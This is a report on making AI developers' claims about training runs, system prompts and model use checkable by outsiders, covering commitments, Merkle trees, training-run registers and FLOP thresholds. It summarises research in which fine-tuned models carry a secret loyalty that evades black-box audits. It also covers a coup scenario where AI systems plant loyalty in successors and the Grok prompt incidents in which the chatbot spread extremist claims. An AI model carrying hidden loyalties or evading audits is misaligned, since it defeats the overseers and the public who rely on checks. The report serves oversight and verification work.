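# Making claims about AI training and model use checkable by outsiders

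## What an insider might allege and what a check requires

Companies that develop large AI models hold nearly all the evidence about how they made those models and how they use them. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most leading companies keep the weights on servers they control, along with the training data, code and usage logs. Outsiders see the model's answers through a chat window or programming interface, plus whatever documents the company publishes. If an employee alleges that the company's leaders trained a model in secret or built a hidden loyalty into one, and the leaders deny it, a regulator or court can do little except weigh one side's word against the other's.

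Engineers and policy researchers have proposed mechanisms that would give outsiders better evidence. They include public registers of training runs, logs that nobody can edit undetected, recomputation of recorded training, cryptographic proofs, and chips that sign a description of the code they run. Almost all of these work only if the company sets them up before the dispute begins. If a company first shows a log after an accusation, outsiders can't tell whether it is genuine.

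Similar disputes have already happened. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an anonymous post on a Chinese website, apparently by someone who had resigned from the company, alleged that its leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the models' training to make their scores look acceptable. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* gives a translation. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, replied that this was "simply not true", in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. Later Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, conceded that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he meant that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.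 That admission concerns which models the team tested and doesn't settle the charge about training data. Although anyone could download the weights of the released Llama 4 models, the dispute over their training still rested on an anonymous post and an executive's denial.

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they allege the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, while OpenAI maintains that they mishandled sensitive information. The company cited an internal probe that had found "a significant breach of trust", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). Parts of this dispute look easy to check, such as Wang's access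 to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company had delegated the access to her for recruiting, that she asked for its removal, and that the IT department failed to remove it. An access log and a support ticket would largely settle this, but OpenAI holds any such records. Records of computation would not settle the larger question of why the company fired them, because that is a question of motive.

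### Five test allegations

Technical mechanisms might be able to settle only narrower allegations, about what certain computers did. In this report, the developer is the company whose claim or denial is in question (called the "prover" in technical papers). The verifier is the outside party that checks it, such as a regulator, an auditor or a court's expert.

In pre-training, the developer adjusts a model's weights until the model predicts enormous amounts of text well. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights further, using selected examples or rewards, to give the model particular skills and behaviors. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, with the weights held fixed. During inference, the developer usually places written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's conversation.

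Five invented allegations will do as test cases:

- The hidden-prompt allegation is that someone secretly added an instruction to the public chatbot's system prompt. It is true if, during some period, the text that the developer's servers placed before users' messages contained the instruction and the version that the developer acknowledged did not.
- The secret-run allegation is that the company carried out a large training run that it did not declare. It is true if chips that the developer owned or rented performed a training computation big enough to need declaring, and no declaration covers it.
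- The planted-loyalty allegation is that someone secretly fine-tuned the released model to favour the chief executive. It is true if the weights now in service came out of a training step that rewarded such favour, and the developer's account of the training leaves that step out.
- The internal-misuse allegation is that executives used an unrestricted internal model for a forbidden purpose. Several facts have to hold together: a version without the usual refusals existed, the executives or someone acting for them sent it requests, and those requests broke a rule in force at the time.
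- The swapped-model allegation is that some customers get a different model from the one that outside experts evaluated. It is true if the weights that produced those customers' answers differ from the weights that the evaluators tested.

Much of the worry behind the planted-loyalty and internal-misuse cases comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which analyzes how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power. It names the leaders of AI projects as the greatest source of risk for secret loyalties, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. In its central scenario, obedient AI systems have replaced most of a company's staff, and the chief executive orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation then builds the same loyalty into its successors, some of which eventually run military equipment. A second danger is exclusive access, where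 a few executives keep the strongest capabilities in strategy or hacking for themselves.

Forethought wants auditors to have the model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its full history of changes and other relevant logs. It asks developers to share who is using their systems, for what, and with how much computing power. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers in case other forms of transparency fail. All of these measures have to work even against the company's most senior people, who might have or demand the permissions needed to bypass them. This requirement makes the problem hard, because ordinary corporate security sends its alerts to executives.

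### What testing the finished model can find

Of the possible checks, questioning the released model requires the least from the developer. It won't work for some allegations, because a secret training run may never lead to a released model, and an executive's private use of a system doesn't change its weights. Questioning the model looks more promising for the planted-loyalty allegation, since the loyalty, if it exists, is in the model.

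Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built such models and then tried to catch them. They started with three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a freely available model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They fine-tuned each version on 60,237 synthetic conversations so that it would encourage a user towards violence or sabotage only when the user held extreme views and acting on them would help one politician, the "principal". Many of the conversations were near misses, in which the user was harmless or the politician was someone else, and the model learned to refuse in those cases.

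The training produced the loyal behaviour in about 70% of fresh conversations that met both conditions, at every size. The behaviour appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked extreme views, and in at most 1% where the politician was different. In ordinary chat, the models behaved almost exactly like the originals.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from outside, with no access to the weights. They used five fixed techniques:

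- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of a confession and letting the model continue;
- doing the same inside a pretend private scratchpad;
- dropping the chat format and having the model complete a sentence about an assistant's secret loyalty;
- letting the model write both sides of a conversation.

They also used Petri, an automated agent that looks for bad behaviour by holding whole conversations with a model. They repeated everything at five levels of prior knowledge.

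| What the auditor knows | Five fixed techniques: share of responses revealing the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from untrained models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The condition that activates the loyalty, without the name | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The politician's name, without the condition | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Little difference |
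| Both | 18% for the 7B model, against 4–8% when the auditor named other politicians | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits, but in 70% for one untrained model |

The zeros are fairly reliable. At the three lowest levels of knowledge, the three main models gave 1,350 responses between them, and none revealed the loyalty. The 17% is a rate per response (5 out of 30, from direct questioning of the 7B model), so an auditor who had the name and kept asking would eventually get a true confession. But the auditor would have trouble recognising it, because models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties. When an AI judge flagged responses as revealing, Lamerton and Roger had to discard about a third of them by hand. They could do that because they knew the right answer, which a verifier would not.

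An employee who alleges a planted loyalty supplies the chief executive's name, which moves the verifier to a lower row of the table. If the employee also knows what triggers the behaviour, the verifier can give the model the same scenarios with the chief executive's name and then with other executives' names, and compare the results. A clear gap would be real evidence for the allegation, but finding no gap would be only weak evidence against it. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the loyalty data to about 3% of the mix with ordinary conversations, the loyalty still took hold, and naming the politician produced a confession in at most 3.3% of responses with any technique.

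These models are small by current standards, and the study did not try methods that examine the weights. Such methods may do better, since earlier work used them to find simple hidden triggers. A broader loyalty, active in many kinds of conversation, might also be easier to notice.

The loyalty was much easier to detect in the training data than in the models. An AI monitor that was not told what to look for read 100 random conversations from each training mix and rated how concerning each one was. When loyalty data made up 12.5% of the mix, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the loyalty set; at about 3%, one of three did. These numbers are tiny, but a single real hit is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more careful attacker could craft data that looks innocent. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that poisoned examples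 can bias a model "while leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Their remedies include tamper-proof logs and auditable records of which data went into training and where it came from. The verifier's best evidence is therefore probably in the developer's records, but the verifier needs a way to establish that those records can be trusted.

### Why a denial is harder to establish than a charge

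How much the records have to prove depends on which side they are supposed to help. The argument goes in steps.

1. Each of the five allegations asserts that at least one event of a certain kind took place, such as one undeclared run or one forbidden session.
2. One authentic record of such an event therefore establishes the allegation, however many other records are missing. Authentic means that the record comes from where it appears to come from, that nobody has altered it since, and that it describes the event in question.
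3. The denial asserts that no event of that kind took place. This is a claim about every event in the period.
4. Records can establish the denial only if they are authentic and also leave out nothing that could have counted. That second property is completeness.
5. A set of records does not reveal its own gaps. If someone deletes one job from a list of 10,000, the result looks just like an honest list of 9,999, unless something independent of the list fixes how many jobs there should be.

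Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. If authentic, the emails confirm that employees gave the warning, but other records are needed to check whether the monitoring was inadequate.

For the fifth step, an independent figure is sometimes available. Compute accounting, for example, compares a developer's total computing capacity with its declared jobs, so an undeclared job shows up as a gap between the two.

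One could object that refutation comes in degrees, and that a long search which finds nothing ought to count for something. It does, but how much depends on a quantity that the accused may control. Let $p$ be the probability the verifier gives the allegation before looking, and $q$ the probability that the records would show the event if it had happened. If the search finds nothing, the probability of the allegation becomes

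$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

Starting from even odds, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that the allegation is true to about 9% if $q = 0.9$, but only to about 47% if $q = 0.1$. An executive who would plant a loyalty in a model would presumably also keep the job out of the logs, so $q$ is closer to 0.1 if the executive had any say in what the logs contain. Mechanisms for completeness are ways to keep $q$ high even when the people under suspicion try to hide evidence.

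To support the planted-loyalty allegation, the employee might hand over a file of fine-tuning conversations that flatter the chief executive and promote his interests, together with a log entry for a job that used it. This evidence could be decisive, but the verifier has to rule out that the employee forged both records, or that both are real and harmless. Safety researchers train disloyal models on purpose to study them, as Lamerton and Roger did. A record that ties the file to the weights the public is using would confirm the allegation.

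Suppose the developer is innocent. It opens its fine-tuning data, and the verifier finds nothing wrong. The employee answers that the developer left out the last stage. The developer produces the list of all jobs on its main cluster, and the employee answers that the job ran somewhere else. Even a small omission could matter. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The developer could open records for months without settling the allegation.

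The developer can escape this regress by accounting for the history of one set of weights, rather than everything its staff ever computed. That history consists of the random numbers that training began from, each stage that changed them, and the saved copy (or checkpoint) that each stage passed to the next, ending in the weights now in service. If every stage, given its recorded inputs, produces the recorded output, the chain has no room for an undisclosed step, and the employee's specific charge fails. The model could still favour the chief executive because of disclosed data that looks innocent or an instruction in the system prompt, but those would be different charges. The secret-run and internal-misuse allegations can't be narrowed in this way, because they cover everything the developer's chips did.

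An honest developer also benefits from keeping complete records, because without them it cannot clear itself of a false accusation, and its denial will look the same as a guilty company's.

### Four questions for any mechanism

Every proposed mechanism produces a record, even if only a signature from a chip, and the same four questions apply to each.

- Who makes it? If the chief executive's subordinates write the log, the log is worth about as much as their independence. Other possible makers include a chip, a device on the network and an outside company, each with its own weaknesses.
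- When does it become fixed? Until someone outside holds a copy or a fingerprint of the record, the developer can rewrite it. The gap between the event and that moment is the window for falsification.
- Is it complete? It should omit nothing of the kind it is supposed to cover, and there should be some reason to believe so other than the developer's assurance. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, examined the records of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents, OpenAI set the period in scope and could redact non-public details, and the investigators returned for a third visit to repair gaps in the data, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
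- Who may read it? Training data and code are trade secrets, and usage logs contain private conversations. A perfect record that no verifier may open settles nothing. If a verifier can open only part of it, an insider's tip about where to look is worth a great deal.

### Fingerprints, signatures and trees

Cryptography helps a lot with some of these questions and very little with others. To see which, suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on four files of conversations, one each for coding, medicine, refusals and manners.

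A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes unpredictably if any bit of the data changes. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The fingerprint is 64 characters long whether the data is a single word or a terabyte of text. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, so a file that matches a fingerprint can be treated as the original.

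If the developer publishes the hash of the medicine file on 1 March, it has made a commitment. The public learns nothing useful about the contents, but the developer can no longer swap the file undetected, because a changed version would not match the hash. If the text is short, such as a system prompt, an outsider could guess it, hash the guess and compare the two hashes. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the text before hashing and reveals the string only when it opens the commitment.

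A digital signature ties a record to its maker. The maker holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The maker uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the matching secret key signed exactly that message. If the head of training signs the list of four files, she cannot easily disown it. The signature does not show that the list is true, and if someone else has her secret key, it does not show that she signed the list.

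Publishing a separate hash for every file becomes awkward when there are millions of them. A Merkle tree reduces them to one. Write $H$ for the hash function and $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ for the hashes of the four files. The developer hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the results together:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34}).$$

The developer publishes only the root. If a verifier later asks for the refusals file, the developer hands it over with $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier hashes the file to get $h_3$, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and checks the result against the published root. The other three files stay private. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the size of the collection, so the verifier needs only 20 for about a million files.

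As a simple use of these tools, Forethought recommends hashing a model's weights immediately after training, storing the hash in several safe places and regularly checking the weights against it. This would reveal later changes to the weights, but not a loyalty already present when the developer computed the hash.

The four-file example has the same weakness. The root fixes the coding, medicine, refusals and manners files as they stood on 1 March, so the verifier can be confident that each is the one the developer committed to. But if the developer also trained on a fifth file, full of praise for the chief executive, and left it out of the tree, these checks would still pass.

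## Published system prompts

The system prompt is probably the easiest of a developer's records to open to outsiders, because it is ordinary writing and short enough to read in one sitting. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) collected nine prompts published by Anthropic and four from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Anthropic's averaged about 11,700 characters and xAI's about 3,200. The prompt is also the quickest place to slip in an instruction, because an employee can edit the text without retraining the model.

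Prompt disclosure means publishing the text a developer's servers place before users' messages, and stating which product, model and dates it applies to. A model specification instead describes how the developer intends its models to behave. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains that staff and AI systems turn the specification into thousands of example questions and answers, then train the model on them for weeks or months. A developer could publish a good specification and still run a partisan prompt that outsiders can't read. Publishing the training data would help outsiders assess the planted-loyalty allegation, but it wouldn't reveal what the servers add to conversations after training.

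### What a published prompt can leave out

A model usually receives text from several sources along with a user's message, and a developer may publish only some of that text.

- **Tool descriptions.** These tell the model how to search the web, create files and so on. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending abusive conversations, although the model could describe the rules for using it. When he asked where they came from, the model replied that they belonged to feature-specific blocks outside the published prompt.
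- **Per-user text.** The Grok prompt that xAI published in May 2025 is a template, with passages that apply only if search or memory is switched on. The servers may also add notes about the particular user.
- **Hidden prompts on the programming interface.** Businesses that build on a model write their own system prompt, and may not know that the developer has put another one in front of it.
- **Retrieved content.** Search results and social media posts can steer an answer as strongly as an instruction can, and the developer's software chooses which of them the model sees.

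OpenAI's GPT-5 had a hidden system prompt on its API. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked the model for the current date and got the right answer. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the right date in French. A model's weights don't change from day to day, so something other than his prompt must have supplied the date. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like the full text of the hidden prompt. It described the model as an assistant accessed through an API, set its verbosity to 3 out of 10, and contained a few technical settings.

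Willison could not confirm the full text, but thought it was accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about its "oververbosity", a word from the extracted text, it gave its setting as about 3 out of 10, a number he had not mentioned. The date is therefore close to certain and the rest fairly likely. Nothing in the text was sinister, but paying customers had to discover it by experiment and could have missed a worse instruction in the same place.

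### Three incidents at xAI

Of the five test cases, only the hidden-prompt allegation has well-documented real examples. All three come from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also answers questions publicly on the social network X.

In February 2025 an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI had not yet published its prompts, but users could extract them because xAI did not stop Grok from repeating them. One user posted the line on 23 February, identifying it as part of the prompt that handles search results, and xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed it the same day, according to posts reproduced in the Latin Times. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. Babuschkin said that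 the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation and that Musk was not involved. Outsiders could not check this from the prompt, which showed the instruction but not who wanted it there.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, the behaviour stopped after a few hours. The next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces, xAI said that someone had evaded its review process and made an unauthorized modification to the prompt of the bot on X, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or release the wording. The version of the instruction that circulated came from Grok itself, and AI Futures Project warns that the model may have invented it. xAI promised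 extra checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its history of changes.

So by July, outsiders had an official text to read. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that a new instruction told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. Another published line told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. A much worse failure had already begun at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, when xAI updated the code behind the bot on X. The bot ran on altered instructions for 16 hours, until the company disabled it, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It praised Hitler, and lawmakers complained in a letter to Musk, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), that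 it had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

Some users blamed the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI deleted on 9 July. The blogger Zvi, in *No, Grok, No*, doubted that such a mild sentence could have been the cause and suspected fine-tuning. On 12 July xAI said instead that the update had revived a set of old instructions. In its statement, quoted by Willison (2025), xAI identified three lines as the cause. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, searched the history of xAI's published prompts for that line and did not find it.

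xAI then published a new prompt and kept revising it. A line added on 15 July told Grok that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The company had found that the model, when someone asked for its opinion, searched for what Musk had said, as the thread quoted by Willison (2025) explains.

Confirmation took less than a day in February, about a day in May and four days in July. July was the only case in which xAI was already publishing its prompts, but it was the slowest because the published file lacked the relevant text and contained another line that looked like the cause. Three cases are too few to establish a trend. In all three, the confirmation came from xAI. If the company had denied the February instruction, outsiders' only evidence would have been the model's output, although it would have been hard to explain why many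 users had extracted the same sentence in separate conversations. In July, outsiders would have had almost no evidence to counter a denial.

### Turning a secret change into a public lie

In an essay written after the May incident, AI Futures Project argues for publishing system prompts even if outsiders cannot check the text. A company that publishes no prompt can add a slanted instruction without contradicting anything it has said. A company that has published its prompt must either publish the slanted instruction too and take the criticism, or run one text while showing another, which is a lie to customers and investors. The essay argues that regulators, journalists and consumers punish explicit lies more harshly than silence, which is why most food companies report calories more or less honestly. The staff who maintain the real prompt would know about the lie, and with legal protection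 and a reward, one of them would report it. The company would then face at least a charge of securities fraud.

The argument applies fairly well to the employee in the hidden-prompt allegation. A leaked instruction proves only that the company gave its chatbot an instruction, as companies routinely do, unless the company has published its system prompt. In that case, a single authentic record of a different prompt in use establishes that the company misled the public.

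It has weak points, though. Whether a company has lied depends on what it promised. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that it covers the "core" prompts of the Claude website and mobile apps, so an unpublished tool description does not contradict it. A developer that wanted to hide an instruction could put it in text that its promise does not cover. Intent is also hard to prove. In July, xAI's published prompt differed from the one in use, but if the company's explanation is true, nobody had lied. An executive caught with a secret instruction could give the same explanation, and a court would need the internal records of the change to reject it. The securities charge would probably also require showing that the prompt mattered to investors, which is easier to imagine if the prompt caused a political scandal than if it contained a subtle preference.

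AI Futures Project concedes that a patient company could get around this by fine-tuning a slant into the model's weights and publishing a prompt that doesn't reveal it. It therefore asks companies to publish the specification as well, so that secretly training towards something else would also be a lie. It adds that the most flagrant abuses so far have used the prompt, because training is too slow for an executive acting on impulse.

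### Whether the published text is the text in use

The July incident is the clearest evidence against taking a published prompt on trust. Willison noted that xAI updated its repository by hand and urged the company to make it update automatically whenever a new prompt went into service. In a listing from September 2026, xAI had last updated the published prompts on 18 November 2025, while three of its other projects had changed on 10 September 2026. It seems more likely that the repository no longer matches the prompts in use than that Grok's prompts stayed the same for ten months.

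Outsiders can try to check a system prompt by asking the model to recite it, but a refusal may not mean the prompt is being kept secret, and a recited text may not be the real prompt. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, for its prompt. The model did not provide it, and its replies indicated that it had instructions not to. Willison first reported this as a retreat from openness. He later added that the refusal might be a display bug, and that a text another user had obtained might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, found by a web search. He could not tell which explanation was right.

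A better test is for a verifier to send the same questions to the public chatbot and to the bare model with the published prompt, and look for differences. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporters used part of this method when they put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, under system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided answering under the prompt of 16 May but gave an answer under the "politically incorrect" prompt of early July. The experiment relied on a dated history of the prompts. However, it shows only how the published prompts affect the model, and a comparison with the public chatbot on 41 questions could miss a hidden instruction that acts only on rare questions.

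Developers would close some of these gaps by making a cryptographic commitment to every version of a prompt. Before using a prompt, the developer would hash its complete text, including tool descriptions and the rules for filling in per-user passages, and give the hash and a start time to an outside party. If someone later alleges that the prompt contained a certain instruction on 14 May, the developer shows the verifier the version for that date, and the verifier checks it against the hash. This takes minutes and costs almost nothing. The commitment could also cover passages that the developer does not publish.

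The dates in a public code repository do not give the same assurance, because whoever writes the history can choose them. Willison openly back-dates the entries in his archive of Anthropic's prompts for convenience, so that each matches the date of the prompt it records. His archive is still useful evidence because it copies Anthropic's page about once a day and Anthropic does not control it, so any later rewriting of a published prompt would show up as a difference between the two. An append-only log would provide the same check more formally.

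None of this shows that the servers used the committed text. If xAI's staff had committed to the file they believed was in use on 7 July, the hash would have matched that file, but the file would not have contained the revived instructions. To guard against this, the serving software would have to compute the hash from the text it is about to give the model, and the verifier would need some reason to think that the operator had not altered that software. The main candidate for providing that reason is hardware attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement of what it loaded.

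An easier but partial check would be for the developer's server to sign a hash of the full prompt behind each answer, which the user could keep as a receipt. One receipt that matched no committed version would be strong evidence of a hidden prompt. Even a thousand matching receipts would be weaker evidence that there was none, since the developer might have used the hidden instruction with other users, or the server might have signed one text and loaded another.

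### Who publishes, and who asks

Anthropic first published its system prompts in August 2024, for three Claude models, and promised to log later changes, VentureBeat reported. It has continued to do so, and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5*, its page for that model, has an entry dated 9 November 2026. Each model has its own page, and older versions stay available. The pages do not cover the programming interface, and Willison notes that they leave out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two other Anthropic products.

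Anthropic's published prompts include instructions on matters that affect the company's own interests. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 told the model how to discuss Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to suspend access to two of its models in order to comply with US export controls. Willison (2026) quotes a passage that tells Claude to confirm the events accurately and not to deny them. Because the prompt is published, readers can judge whether that instruction is fair.

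Few other companies have followed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing the system prompts of their leading systems. It found no such disclosure at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. It also noted that the European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

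Researchers who study prompts depend heavily on leaks. Neumann and colleagues assembled 1,309 prompts, of which only 32 came from official channels. Most of the rest were instructions for small custom chatbots. Another 170 were for general products and came from popular online collections, many of which consist of text that users extracted.

They also surveyed 109 people, and 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, but only 27% wanted the full text and 23% preferred a summary. People most often wanted the information when they first used a system (60%), when it was updated (55%) or when they opened its settings (55%). The sample is small and leans towards regular users of AI, so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. A summary might satisfy many users, but for checking an allegation, the difference between a summary and the full text matters more than how many people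 want transparency, because a dishonest developer would leave a secret instruction out of a summary.

The US government can ask for more as a customer. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the order, vendors may show neutrality by disclosing the system prompt or other documentation. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget director's subsequent instructions, tells agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guides for users, and a channel for complaints. System prompts are not among the four, but an agency may request them if it thinks it needs further information.

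Vendors make their disclosures to the agency, not to the public. The memo does not apply to national security systems, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticizes it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memo tells agencies to make the disclosure requirements they choose material to payment, so a vendor that supplied a false prompt might lose the contract. But an agency that receives a prompt at purchase might not learn of later changes, since the memo only advises agencies to consider asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features.

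A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, would protect vendors further. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June 2026 revision exempts source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. A vendor could argue that its prompt is a trade secret. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the agency received the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

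### Safeguards, trade secrets and redaction

Developers have two serious reasons to keep prompts private. Someone who can read the exact wording of a safeguard can look for a request that gets around it, and 73% of the people Neumann and colleagues surveyed accepted that publication carries security risks. Competitors can also copy wording that took a long time to get right.

Both drawbacks are real but look modest for most of a prompt. People who want to defeat safeguards already extract and trade prompts, and the most popular of the collections that Neumann and colleagues used had nearly 66,000 stars (similar to bookmarks) in July 2025. Secrecy keeps the text from ordinary users and courts more reliably than from attackers. Anthropic has also published prompts for more than two years, through many new models, and would probably have stopped if the damage were large. This is weaker evidence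 about the parts it still withholds, since it may withhold them because publishing them would do more damage.

Some passages should stay secret. A prompt might forbid the model to mention a particular shortcut to building a weapon, and publishing that instruction would reveal the shortcut. AI Futures Project would let the developer black out such a passage if the developer says what kind of material is missing and has outside experts confirm that the passage contains nothing else. The developer could strengthen this confirmation by hashing the prompt section by section in a Merkle tree. The experts would sign the hash of the section they read, and anyone could then check that the section belongs to the prompt the developer committed to, without reading the section.

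The experts' contract would also have to guarantee at least the right to refuse to sign and to say so publicly. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, citing worries about trade secrets, according to a Reuters investigation described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). If an expert needs the developer's permission to announce that a blacked-out passage also praises the chief executive, the expert's signature gives outsiders little assurance.

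Every change to a redacted passage needs a new signature, and xAI edited Grok's prompt at least three times in one week of July 2025. Outside review can keep up with that pace only if the redacted passages are short and rarely change, and the rest of the prompt is published.

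## Compulsory registration of training runs

A published system prompt gives outsiders no information about a model that the developer has trained but not released. They can't ask about such a model unless they know it exists. The simplest remedy is to require developers to report their training runs.

Registration is a legal duty to tell an authority about a training run. Licensing would also require the developer to get permission before starting, and verification means testing whether the developer's statement is true. Under a pure registration rule, a developer could start training the day after filing an entry, and the authority would only have to keep the entry. This makes registration cheap and quick to introduce, but an entry is only an unverified claim when it is filed, and it becomes useful later if somebody contradicts it.

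### What an entry should hold

A verifier would want six fields, and none of the laws described below asks for all of them.

| Field | What the developer files | Use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Planned start and end | The authority can match it against the dates an insider gives |
| Site | Every data centre involved, including rented ones | The verifier knows whose machine records to ask for |
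| Computing | Estimated operations, with the number and type of chips | A much larger run at the same site would not fit the entry |
| Purpose | For example, a public chatbot or an internal research tool | A different use contradicts a signed statement |
| Responsible officer | The name and signature of one person | Someone is personally answerable for a false entry |
| Commitment to the training plan | A hash of the plan | The developer can't rewrite the plan after an accusation |

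The plan would list the data sources, the code version, the settings and the intended stages of training. The developer would file only a hash of the plan and keep the plan to show to a verifier if a dispute arises.

Long training runs rarely go exactly to plan, because engineers restart them after hardware failures and change the mix of data. The register would therefore need dated amendments, plus a closing entry with the amount of computing actually used and a hash of the final weights. Even then, the commitment shows only what the developer said it would do. Checking that the run followed the plan requires recomputing at least parts of the run.

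### Thresholds in arithmetic operations

No authority wants an entry for every student project, so the rules apply only above a certain size. Regulators usually measure size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of numbers that make up a model. The EU's main threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP. For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a good approximation of the training computation is

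$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Consider two models trained on the same 15 trillion tokens:

- With 70 billion parameters, the total is $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$, which is below the threshold.
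- With 400 billion parameters, it is $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission also accepts an estimate from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U,$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the running time in seconds, $H$ each chip's peak speed and $U$ the fraction of that speed the run achieves. An insider is more likely to know these numbers than the parameter count.

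Besides pre-training, the Commission counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate private synthetic data toward the total, even if the developer later discards the data. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any "teacher" model whose abilities the developer transfers to a smaller one. A developer could therefore train a very large teacher, keep it inside the company, and release a student model whose total is under the threshold. Whether the developer must also notify the Commission about the teacher depends on how the law treats models that never leave the company.

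The Commission also tolerates an error of 30% in the estimate. A developer that honestly expected $8 \times 10^{24}$ might end up at $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, just over the threshold. It would have to notify the Commission once it realised this, but a run that close to the threshold would be weak grounds for accusing it of secrecy.

### The rules in December 2026

**European Union.** The EU AI Act comes closest to registration among the laws now in force. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching $10^{25}$ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Article 52* gives the text as of July 2026. Since companies allocate computing well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the amount a model will use before the main pre-training run, and to notify it then if the estimate is over the threshold.

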